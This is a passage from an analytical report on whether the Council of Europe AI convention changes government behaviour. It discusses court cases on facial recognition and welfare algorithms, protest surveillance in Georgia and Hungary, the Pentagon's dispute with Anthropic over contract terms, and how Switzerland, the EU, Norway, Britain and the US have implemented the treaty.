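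Glukhin said the police told him that the cameras had identified him, but the police reports referred only to "operational-search activities". Russian law did not require officers to record their use of facial recognition, so he had little chance of proving it. The European Court still accepted his account, because the government had not explicitly denied it and nothing else explained how the police had found him so fast. As in the SyRI case, the judges did not let a government benefit from withholding information from the people affected.

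In July 2023, the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It found no "pressing social need" for the police to use highly intrusive technology against a peaceful man who had endangered nobody. The court also held that governments need detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, and even stronger ones for live use. Cocito (2024) notes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the ruling does not rule out police use of the technology if such rules exist.

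By then, the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, in March 2022, over the invasion of Ukraine, and the ECHR had stopped binding Russia six months later. The court could still hear the case because the events took place before that, but Russian officials had not communicated with the court since March 2022. In June 2022, Russia passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. Its refusal to comply was therefore unrelated to the court's ruling on facial recognition.

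For this reason, the case is weak evidence of how a current member would respond to such a ruling. It is more useful as a precedent in the 46 countries whose courts still follow Strasbourg, where a judge could cite it against a police force that used facial recognition to track down a peaceful protester for a minor offence. The Thompson case does not show how far British judges would follow this precedent, because the claimants did not argue that the scans were disproportionate.

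### Why national courts mattered

The Dutch and British cases support one of the main arguments for weak treaties, which is that a treaty can change a government's conduct without any penalty from abroad if national courts are independent. National judges decided both cases, neither reached Strasbourg, and no foreign government threatened to retaliate. The legal consequences were mild (a declaration in Britain and a statute left without effect in the Netherlands), yet both governments accepted them. In the third dispute, the only one that an international court decided, the ruling had no effect on the government that lost.

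But the ECHR is not a weak treaty, and these judges benefited from its strengths even though the Strasbourg court took no part in the cases. Article 8 gives "everyone" a right, whereas the AI convention mostly requires governments to adopt or maintain measures. Dutch judges can set aside a statute only if it conflicts with a treaty provision that is definite enough to apply directly. The AI convention's duty to give people information "where appropriate and applicable" is probably not definite enough.

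The judges could also draw on decades of Strasbourg case law. The Hague court relied heavily on S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom, a 2008 judgment about police files of DNA and fingerprints, for the rule that such systems need safeguards against abuse. Without an international court, that judgment would not exist. The governments also knew that Bridges and the Dutch groups could go to Strasbourg if they lost at home, a route the AI convention does not offer.

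The court rulings also do not fully explain why SyRI ended while British police kept their cameras. In both countries, the judges objected mainly to missing rules and safeguards, which a government can supply. The British police wanted the technology enough to add them. The Dutch government evidently did not want SyRI enough to disclose its model, perhaps because it had used the system so little. A treaty that people can invoke in court may often work by making systems harder to run, so that governments drop the ones they value least.

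We cannot infer from three famous cases how often this happens. Campaign groups choose cases they expect to win or publicise, and can only challenge systems they have heard of. South Wales Police used its cameras openly, and the Dutch government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette. The ECHR also applies to intelligence services, but someone they score in secret has much less evidence to bring before a judge.

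### Will judges use the AI convention?

Supporters of the AI convention argue that judges could use it to interpret enforceable rights, even if people cannot enforce the convention itself. Stoyanova and the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, whom she cites, both expect judges to do this.

Convention 108 is a good precedent because it contributed to a ruling that changed what the police did, even though nobody could enforce the treaty directly. In S. and Marper, the European Court cited the convention's limits on how much personal data a government may keep and for how long. The court ruled that Britain had violated Article 8 by indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Britain changed the law in 2012, and the Hague court drew on the judgment in 2020.

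The European Court may be able to consult the AI convention before it is in force. In Demir and Baykara v. Turkey (2008), it held that it could consult treaties that the government in question had not ratified. In Glukhin, it quoted at length from a non-binding United Nations report on technology and protests.

Still, the AI convention would probably not have changed any of the three cases. It might not have applied to SyRI, since a simple decision tree of the kind the Dutch government described may fall outside its definition of AI. Even if it had applied, the GDPR's principles were more specific. In Bridges, a judge could have cited the convention's duty to assess risks, but the Equality Act already required the police to look into bias. In Glukhin, the European Court demanded detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, which goes beyond anything in the convention on that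 subject.

The argument is also partly circular. Stoyanova emphasises that the AI convention takes much of its content from existing human rights law, and she accepts that this law is not yet very precise about AI. A judge who consults the convention to learn what Article 8 requires of an algorithm may therefore find little more than an instruction to respect human rights.

The AI convention could be more useful where existing law has a gap. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and governments often argue that an official took the final decision. The Hague court avoided ruling on whether the restriction still applies in that case. Article 14 of the AI convention also covers decisions that a system "substantially informed", so a judge could cite it in favour of a family whose benefits an official had stopped because of a score. The EU's highest court had already narrowed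 this gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The AI convention would therefore add more in Council of Europe countries outside the EU.

Governments could quote the convention too. The European Court tends to give states more freedom where they have not agreed on a common standard. A ministry could argue that Article 8 cannot require more than the AI treaty that 46 governments negotiated, which requires notice only "where appropriate". A claimant could reply that the convention provides that nothing in it limits existing human rights. But a court could still treat the vague wording as a sign that governments disagree.

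Any influence will also take time. Almost four years passed between Glukhin's arrest and the judgment in his favour. The AI convention can take effect in February 2027 at the earliest, and at that pace, someone whom the police scan that month would get a Strasbourg ruling at the end of 2030.

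## Government AI used for national security

The court cases on welfare fraud and street cameras concerned everyday government work, most of which the AI convention would cover. How much it leaves out depends on how often governments use AI for national security or defence and how freely they can apply those labels to other work. Recent disputes in Georgia, Hungary and the United States give some idea. Georgia and the United States have signed the convention, while Hungary would come under it through the European Union.

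### Georgian protesters and street cameras

Georgia signed the AI convention the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. Twelve weeks later, the ruling party, Georgian Dream, suspended talks on joining the EU, and large protests began outside parliament in Tbilisi. The authorities then raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold, to 5,000 lari (about €1,620), more than two months' average pay.

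Cameras let the police fine people without stopping them. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* describes a protester called Nino, whom face recognition software identified from footage of her trying to cross a road. The authorities accused her of starting a blockade and fined her 5,000 lari. The court never sent her the ticket, and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen. She had to crowdfund the money.

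It is hard to say how many cases like this there are, because two reported totals for the fines are too far apart to support a firm estimate. JAMnews' *Protesters in Georgia fined a total of 2 million lari* cites the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, which reported that police used facial recognition cameras as their only evidence. At 5,000 lari each, the 2 million lari total comes to 400 fines. The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines* cites an opposition party that put the fines for a single month at more than $6.5 million.

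The equipment is better documented. In April 2026, the interior ministry ran 9,822 cameras, including 2,589 that read licence plates, according to the Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026). The network is linked to facial recognition software from several suppliers. One supplier, a Moscow company with ties to Russia's security service, has sold the ministry its Polyface system since 2013, according to Formula News' *Georgia has used FSB-linked Russian facial-recognition system since 2013* (2026). The ministry therefore had this software for more than a decade before these protests.

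The ministry describes the fines as traffic enforcement and says it issues them only when there are too few demonstrators to justify blocking the road. By that account, the fines don't involve national security, so the AI convention would apply in full if it were in force and Georgia had ratified it. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists arbitrary surveillance that restricts freedom of assembly among AI's threats to democracy. Georgia would then have to assess that risk, document the system and give someone like Nino an effective way to complain.

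But the ministry could easily change its account. In 2025, Georgian prosecutors investigated several civil society groups for sabotage over their support for protesters. If the government said that identifying demonstrators was part of the same effort, the convention would give nobody the power to reject that claim.

So far, very little has restrained the Georgian police. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) reports that newer laws punish routine protest activity with criminal-level sanctions, and that police have detained people for wearing masks, which are also the simplest defence against facial recognition cameras. A report for the OSCE (2026), the European security organisation, found "marked democratic backsliding" and a pattern of violence and other abuses against protesters. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group, has announced a legal challenge to the use of facial recognition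 for fines. Georgia is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and the case of the Moscow metro protester Glukhin concerned much the same conduct, so a Georgian protester would have a strong claim in Strasbourg. However, the judgment would probably come years after the protests had ended.

### Hungary's ban on Pride marches

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let the police ban assemblies that broke a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to children. It also made attending a banned assembly an infraction (a minor offence), with a fine of up to €500. Until then, police could use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by jail. The new law allowed it for all infractions, even jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) objected that the authorities could collect the fines like taxes and that people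 had no effective remedy.

National courts ruled both ways. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, twice overturned police bans on a march that the police thought might turn into Budapest Pride, because the police had not produced adequate evidence, but it upheld a third ban, as ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records. Police also banned Budapest Pride itself, but an estimated 300,000 people marched on 28 June 2025. Facial recognition vans appeared there and at a smaller march in Pécs, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The police later said they would not fine people for attending the Budapest march. The crowd's size may have protected the marchers better than any law did, because identifying 300,000 faces and processing the fines would have been an enormous task.

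In early 2026, prosecutors instead charged two organisers, Budapest mayor Gergely Karácsony and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the march in Pécs. In March, judges suspended both cases and asked the Constitutional Court whether the law was clear enough and compatible with international and EU law.

Hungary's government justified its law as child protection rather than national security, so the EU's AI Act applied. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. These exceptions do not cover identifying people for attending a banned march. The Act's rules on identifying people later from recordings are less strict, and they had not yet taken effect in 2025.

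This distinction made it easier for the European Commission to wait. When the law passed, a spokesman said the Commission would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The Commission also said that legality would depend on whether the police matched faces in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, but marchers cannot see which the police are doing. In September 2025, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* called for infringement proceedings over the Act. A year after the law passed, ECNL still described Hungary's use of facial recognition as unchallenged.

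The Commission had more success against the 2021 law, over which it began proceedings that year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 that the law breached EU law, as eucrim's *Hungary* reports. But Hungarian voters had already removed Viktor Orbán's government earlier that month. His successor, Péter Magyar, took office in May, and the police approved that year's Budapest Pride on 29 May, according to Lavers (2026).

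In October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law. Magyar said the change would bring Hungary into line with EU rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The ruling gave him a legal reason to act, but the election probably mattered more. Orbán's government had earlier defied an EU ruling on asylum despite a fine of €200 million.

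The wider police power may have outlasted its original purpose. XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026) reports that rights groups asked the new government in June to repeal facial recognition for minor offences along with the rules on Pride. Hürriyet Daily News's account of the October vote mentions no such repeal. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the government's reforms important but unfinished.

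The AI convention would have covered these marches too, because agreements that the EU ratifies bind its members under EU law. But it would have added little, since nobody enforced the AI Act against the vans even though that law was already binding, far more specific about facial recognition, and enforceable in court.

### The AI Act's own security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a state agency or a company. If an intelligence service lends its face-matching software to the police for ordinary crimes, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. Hungary's government might have tried to avoid the Act by describing Pride as a threat to national security, but it would have been very hard to present a ban on marches, which the police enforced with fines for minor offences, as exclusively a security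 matter.

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. In April 2021, the Commission proposed excluding only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022, national governments extended the exclusion to defence and national security in the Council of the EU's common position. They relied on a clause in the EU's founding treaty under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The European Parliament kept the narrower military exclusion in its June 2023 position, but the governments' version largely prevailed in the final talks that December.

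A 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice gave the governments a particular reason to want explicit wording. In a case that the campaign group Privacy International brought against Britain, the court ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Britain had required telecoms companies to pass data in bulk to its intelligence agencies, and the court held that EU privacy law applied because the measure regulated what the companies did. The AI Act excludes a company that runs a model solely for a spy agency, as well as the agency itself, which makes it much harder to argue that the Act applies because a company is involved.

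The AI convention's exemption is looser than the AI Act's, since it covers activities "related to" national security. Both texts still cover other uses of the same system, so the difference in wording may matter less than who interprets it. A regulator or a citizen can bring a dispute over the AI Act before a national court, which can refer it to the Court of Justice. The judges cannot review a genuine security system under the Act, but they can decide whether the exclusion applies, a role no court has under the convention.

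### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American dispute concerned uses much closer to those the exemptions were written for. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms, but Anthropic refused.

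On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Donald Trump also directed federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, as Beck (2026) reports in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Two courts, applying different statutes, took opposite views of the government's security claim. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found that it had acted to punish a critic. She called this an "empty invocation of national security", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic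 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, the legal writer Samuel Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

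The AI convention would not have settled either of the disputed uses, even if the United States had ratified it. Autonomous weapons are a matter of national defence, which the treaty excludes entirely. Surveillance is less clear-cut because the exemption depends on its purpose. The government could exempt a model that searches Americans' data for spies, but not one that searches the same data for tax evaders, and it would decide for itself which purpose applied.

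The dispute was about what the department was permitted to do with Claude, and it does not establish that the department had used Claude for mass surveillance or planned to. But the department demanded permission for any lawful use, which would have left the law as the only limit. American law has gaps, and agencies have, for example, bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A treaty could in principle close such a gap, but this one lets a government leave it open wherever national security is involved.

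For a while, Anthropic's contract constrained the department in exactly the two areas that the convention leaves out, but this depended on the department wanting Anthropic as a supplier. MeriTalk reports that even Lin described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Anthropic wins both cases, it will have protected its right to refuse, but the department can still look for a company that accepts its terms. Americans worried about surveillance would need Congress to change the law.

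### How much do the exemptions remove?

Critics of the AI convention expect governments to apply its national-security exemption too broadly. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, called the convention's principles and duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats". SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, which quotes her, adds that a state can define nearly anything as national security when geopolitical tension is high.

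The governments of Georgia and Hungary described their surveillance as traffic enforcement and child protection rather than national security, which would have left it within the convention. For these uses, the lack of enforcement was a more serious weakness than the exemption. But the two weaknesses are connected, because a government has no reason to claim an exemption from duties that nobody enforces. If the Conference of the Parties began to question police surveillance seriously, or national judges began to cite the convention, governments would have more reason to label their surveillance as national security, and they can do so without telling anyone.

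We can't infer from these cases what share of government AI is exempt. They became public because protesters saw the cameras, parliament debated the law or a company went to court. An intelligence agency's model for ranking suspects is unlikely to become public in any of these ways. Only the American uses fall mainly under the exemptions, but they may resemble hidden government AI more closely than the Georgian and Hungarian uses do.

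### The condition on human rights

The convention lets governments exempt security activities on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law. During the negotiations, the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations (CINGO) argued that this was not enough. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* proposed either leaving national security out of the text or mentioning it only as a reason for limiting particular rights, by means that were lawful, necessary and proportionate.

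A limit and an exemption differ mostly in what a government agency has to justify. Suppose an agency rates an air traveller as a threat and refuses to tell her why. If national security were only a ground for limiting her right to information, the agency would have to show that secrecy was necessary in her case. Under an exemption, it only has to show that its work relates to national security, and the duty to inform her does not apply.

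Defenders reply that the agency must still obey every other treaty that binds its country. The explanatory report names several, including the European Convention on Human Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This argument is good for Council of Europe members, who cannot use the AI convention to avoid the European Court of Human Rights. It also explains why states protective of their intelligence services could agree to the text.

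The protection varies a good deal among other signatories. The United States has never ratified the American Convention. When it ratified the UN Covenant, it declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts. It also has not accepted the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Japan has not accepted that protocol either, but Canada has.

The wording can also be read more strictly, with respect for human rights as a condition of the exemption. A security programme that violated human rights would then lose its exemption, and all the duties in the AI convention would apply to it. If the phrase is only a reminder, the violation breaches other treaties but the programme stays exempt. The stricter reading would let other governments raise the programme at the Conference of the Parties, but they would have to know about it, and no judge could impose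 that reading on a government that preferred the weaker one. On this point the critics are right that the condition adds almost nothing by itself, and its value depends on the courts that enforce the other treaties.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The best evidence for the defenders is Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 that British intelligence was collecting huge amounts of traffic from internet cables. The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled unanimously that the British rules on bulk interception had violated the rights to private life and freedom of expression.

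The court divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency collects a mass of messages, then searches them with selectors such as an email address. Analysts read some of the results, and the agency stores, uses or shares what they find. The court considered each stage more intrusive than the one before and required "end-to-end safeguards".

An independent body must approve the operation at the start, once the agency has defined its purpose and scope. The agency must assess at every stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and someone independent must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards. Britain had failed because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not set out the categories of selectors, and analysts could search for a named person without prior internal authorisation. The court also required a judge or another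 independent body to approve searches aimed at journalists' confidential material.

The ruling still lets governments intercept communications in bulk, including the messages of people not suspected of anything, and gives them wide discretion to decide whether they need to. The judges also voted 12 to five to accept Britain's rules for receiving intercepted material from foreign agencies. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, objected that the court had opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe. His criticism has some merit, because a government that follows the required procedure can keep collecting nearly everyone's messages, much as British police could keep scanning crowds after the Bridges case.

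The case shows that security services can be subject to legal review. The court did not require the applicants to prove that anyone had read their messages. It can examine a secret surveillance law itself when the people it may affect have no effective remedy in their own country. This removes one of the main obstacles Lupu identified, the need for evidence that only the government has.

The judgment itself had less effect on British practice. It concerned rules that Britain had already replaced under a 2016 law, which required a senior judge to approve ministers' warrants for bulk interception. Snowden's disclosures and the public argument that followed had more to do with that reform than the ruling, which came later. After the ruling, Britain did add independent approval for searches of journalists' material. The applicants had waited nearly eight years for the judgment, and without the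 leak they would have known little about the programme they challenged.

A less willing government can also ignore such a ruling. In Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary (2016), the European Court found that Hungary's law on secret surveillance violated the right to private life, partly because a minister could authorise surveillance without independent control. Hungary had not fixed the law by 2024.

AI could also undermine the court's distinction between stages. The judges treated the early stages as less intrusive because analysts never look at most of the messages that an agency collects. A language model can read and summarise all of them, so the search may now reveal as much about a person as an analyst once did. The court could respond by demanding stricter safeguards earlier, but first it would have to learn that an agency was using such a model. The AI convention's duties to document systems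 and assess their risks would have helped it find out, but governments can exempt the agency from them.

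## What signatories of the AI convention have done since signing

The AI convention would apply most fully to civilian government work, such as paying benefits, collecting taxes and issuing permits. It is not yet in force, so no government has had to file a report or answer questions at a Conference of the Parties. Any effect so far would have come from governments preparing to ratify it, or from people in signatory countries citing it. Switzerland is the most promising case, because its officials recorded what the treaty would require them to change and what they would do without it.

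### Switzerland's planned law

Switzerland had no general law on AI when its government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the convention and amend Swiss law to fit it. Switzerland signed six weeks later. The decision drew on *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry. Government lawyers compared the convention with federal law article by article for that report.

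The lawyers thought Swiss law already did enough to protect democratic processes and ensure public consultation, but fell short on transparency, remedies and procedural safeguards. They found that Switzerland would need new legal provisions on risk management and oversight of AI. For example, data protection law required some impact assessments, but no law required them for AI systems in general.

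Switzerland's justice ministry is drafting a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The public consultation will take place in spring 2027, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October. The Federal Chancellery had earlier promised, in *Regulation of AI*, a bill for consultation by the end of 2026.

A delay of a few months is short compared with the steps that follow. The Federal Council must send the bill to parliament, and citizens can then demand a referendum on ratification. Switzerland last rewrote its data protection law partly so that it could ratify Convention 108+. Consultation on that rewrite began in December 2016, and the new law took effect in September 2023. At the same pace, the AI law would take effect around the end of 2033.

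In the meantime, the Swiss government is encouraging voluntary measures. In February 2026, ministers met people from business, universities and campaign groups to discuss codes of ethics and industry commitments, including ideas from the media and energy industries. The government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) presents these as ways to carry out the convention during the several years that legislation usually takes. In October, OFCOM published a guide to help companies and trade associations write their own codes.

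OFCOM also surveyed every federal agency about current and planned AI measures in areas such as transport, energy and health. Supporters of self-reporting expect a treaty to make ministries collect this kind of information, and Switzerland started before it had any duty to report. But money is short, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* links to the magazine's September report that the federal administration had two million francs for its AI strategy and had dropped two of the planned measures.

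### Minimum and fuller versions

The convention leaves so much to national law that OFCOM could outline two quite different ways of carrying it out. The measures in the table are examples for the government to consider, and it has not committed to them.

| | Minimum version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Lighter duties than public bodies, and only where fundamental rights apply between private parties | Duties about as extensive as those of public bodies |
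| Public register | AI systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems too |
| Risk assessment | Public bodies and a limited group of private ones, in less detail | More private bodies, in more detail, perhaps with an authority's approval |
| Supervision | Existing regulators, which could investigate but not issue orders or penalties | Regulators that could also issue orders and penalties |
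| Coordination | An existing agency or network | Possibly a new office |

Even the minimum version could help people who do not know that an algorithm affected them. Swiss data protection law requires notice of fully automated decisions, and OFCOM suggests adding rules for partly automated ones. Under such rules, a federal agency that refused someone a payment after an official had looked at a risk score might have to tell that person about the score. The convention requires such notice only "where appropriate and applicable".

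This would not necessarily help a family on welfare, because the cantons and municipalities run most social assistance in Switzerland. The cantons also run most of the police. OFCOM's legal comparison covered only federal law, and each canton would have to carry out the convention within its own areas of responsibility. The 26 cantons could therefore each decide separately what the treaty requires for much of the government AI that affects people directly.

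OFCOM concluded that self-regulation by companies would not be enough to meet Switzerland's obligations under the convention. This is a stricter reading than the drafters' explanatory report, which allows voluntary measures. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the law firm CMS nevertheless expects little direct effect on business. The main exceptions are cases where fundamental rights apply between private parties, and suppliers whose government contracts pass the duties on to them.

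The Federal Council also considered copying much of the EU's AI Act. This might eventually have made it easier to export Swiss products that contain AI, but only if Switzerland and the EU updated their agreement on recognising each other's product tests, and they couldn't do that before 2028. The government chose the treaty without the EU's product rules. In October 2026 it said it wanted new laws to be as specific to each sector as possible, with general rules only in key areas of fundamental rights, which sounds closer to the minimum version.

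### Would Switzerland have acted anyway?

OFCOM's report also describes what the government would have done without ratifying. Each ministry would have kept amending the laws in its own area, and the Federal Council would have proposed no general AI rules for the time being. OFCOM expected this to leave gaps, especially over whether people could understand how an AI system had reached a decision. Researchers who study treaties usually have to estimate what a government would otherwise have done, so this official description, written before the decision, is unusually good evidence.

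This evidence is not neutral, because the officials were comparing options for ministers and their own office, OFCOM, was closely involved in the treaty. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, was a senior official there. The Federal Council had asked for a review of AI regulation in November 2023, six months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention, and campaigners and members of parliament were already asking for clearer rules. Even without the treaty, Switzerland might have passed a general law a few years later, perhaps one closer to the EU's.

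The treaty probably determined what the bill covers, since the planned rules match the gaps that the lawyers found when they compared Swiss law with the treaty. It is less clear whether there would have been a bill without it. Switzerland is also a poor guide to other signatories, because its government chaired the negotiations and so has an unusual interest in making the treaty succeed.

In 2020, Switzerland's Federal Council adopted seven guidelines for the use of AI in federal agencies. In a 2024 survey, officials knew the guidelines and found them easy to understand, but the guidelines were so general that they had only a limited effect on the design of particular projects. Just over a third of respondents wanted changes, mainly more detail. A Swiss law that merely repeated the convention's principles would probably have a similarly small effect on agencies' projects.

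### The EU's AI Act

The EU decided to carry out the convention "exclusively" through its AI Act and other EU law, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). It had passed the AI Act before the convention opened for signature. The Commission did little to suggest that ratification would change the EU's own rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the Act already covers most of the convention's duties in more detail, and presents the convention as a chance to promote trustworthy AI outside the EU.

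The EU may influence the convention more than the convention influences the EU. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the treaty took effect with the minimum of five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The parties must agree on the voting rules by consensus, so the others could reject this. In that case, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the convention alongside the EU.

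The Council also wants the Commission to avoid discussing national security uses of AI at the Conference. The EU, which has most of the votes, would therefore not discuss the uses that most need outside questioning.

### The postponement and systems already in use

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and soon postponed many of the duties it relies on to implement it. It did so through an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it adopted on 8 July. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as welfare, policing and migration, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

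The postponed duties are much more specific than anything in the convention. A public authority will normally have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Before first using such a system, the authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database. Anyone significantly affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. A family whose benefits stopped because of a fraud score could use these rights to find out about the score and challenge it.

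Authorities have even longer to bring older systems into line. A high-risk system already on the market before the new starting date falls under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The original AI Act already contained that deadline, so the amendment changes little for a city that has used the same fraud model since 2025. It matters more for a city that starts using one in March 2027. The original timetable would have required that city to comply from the first day, but the city can now wait until August 2030 if it does not change the model's design.

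Some later purchases may also qualify for the extra time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a system qualifies if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the duties begin. So a city could apparently buy a system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the supplier had sold the same model elsewhere in 2027. This gives authorities a reason to choose older models and to avoid improving them.

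The official reasons for the delay are practical. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made the Act harder to comply with than expected. An agency cannot easily prove that its software meets an unfinished standard. But ratifying the convention did not stop the EU from postponing its main means of carrying it out. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and the treaty's approval and the amendment then went through the same institutions within months of each other. The convention may have discouraged deeper cuts, but the official reasons give no evidence that it did.

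The delay could also create a gap in the EU's compliance. If the convention took effect in February 2027, the EU would be bound ten months before the AI Act's main duties applied to new high-risk systems, and three and a half years before the deadline for older systems used by public authorities. Until then, it would have to rely on data protection law, equality law and the parts of the AI Act that already apply, such as its bans. That may be enough, because the convention's duties are general, and no court could rule against the EU for breaking them.

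Not all of the amendment weakens protection. It lets more organisations process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to check AI for bias, and the official examples include tools that score applications for public permits. But it also relaxes the duty on organisations that use AI to train their staff. They previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and must now take measures to support such learning. The Commission had listed digital skills among the subjects that both the convention and the AI Act cover. The weaker duty still fits the convention, which only requires governments to encourage digital literacy.

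### Norway and Britain

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area, so it normally adopts EU product rules. In June 2025, nine months after signing the convention, the government published a draft law to bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law. Norway would almost certainly have drafted the same law without the convention. Its promise to apply the convention's duties to private companies is also less demanding than it looks, because the AI Act covers companies anyway.

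Norway's government has meanwhile been trying to increase the use of AI. Three weeks after signing the treaty, it published a digital strategy under which 80% of public agencies should use AI during 2025 and all of them by 2030. This does not conflict with the convention, which commits governments to managing the risks of AI but not to using less of it.

When Britain signed the convention, the government announced that it would strengthen existing laws once the treaty was ratified and in effect. The clearest legal change since then has instead loosened the rules on automated decisions. British law used to let a computer make a significant decision about someone by itself only in a few situations, such as when the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, allows such decisions much more widely, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive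 data such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

The treaty probably had little to do with this change. The previous government had proposed much the same one before Britain signed, to simplify data rules for business, and its bill failed only because of the 2024 election. The earlier, stricter rule could satisfy the convention, and the looser one in the new Act probably does too, since its safeguards resemble those in Articles 14 and 15.

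Britain also adopted its main transparency rule for government algorithms before it signed the convention. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish records of algorithms that they use in decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with people. Compliance was slow at first, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January. If Britain ratified the convention, it could cite this requirement as a measure it "maintains", so campaigners would gain more from a deadline for the missing records than from another general promise.

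### American civilian agencies

The United States already had detailed rules for civilian agencies' use of AI when it signed the convention in September 2024. That March, the White House budget office had issued memorandum M-24-10 on AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December to adopt minimum practices or stop using such systems, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. They had to test the systems, look for discrimination, and tell people when AI had influenced a decision to deny them something, such as a benefit. Where practicable, they also had to let people choose a human instead.

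President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind this memorandum on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed a new order requiring the budget office to revise the rules so that they would not hold back American AI. The office issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April.

The new memorandum kept more of the earlier requirements than its change of tone suggested. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. But the memorandum dropped the general requirements to notify people after an adverse decision, offer an opt-out, and look for and reduce discrimination.

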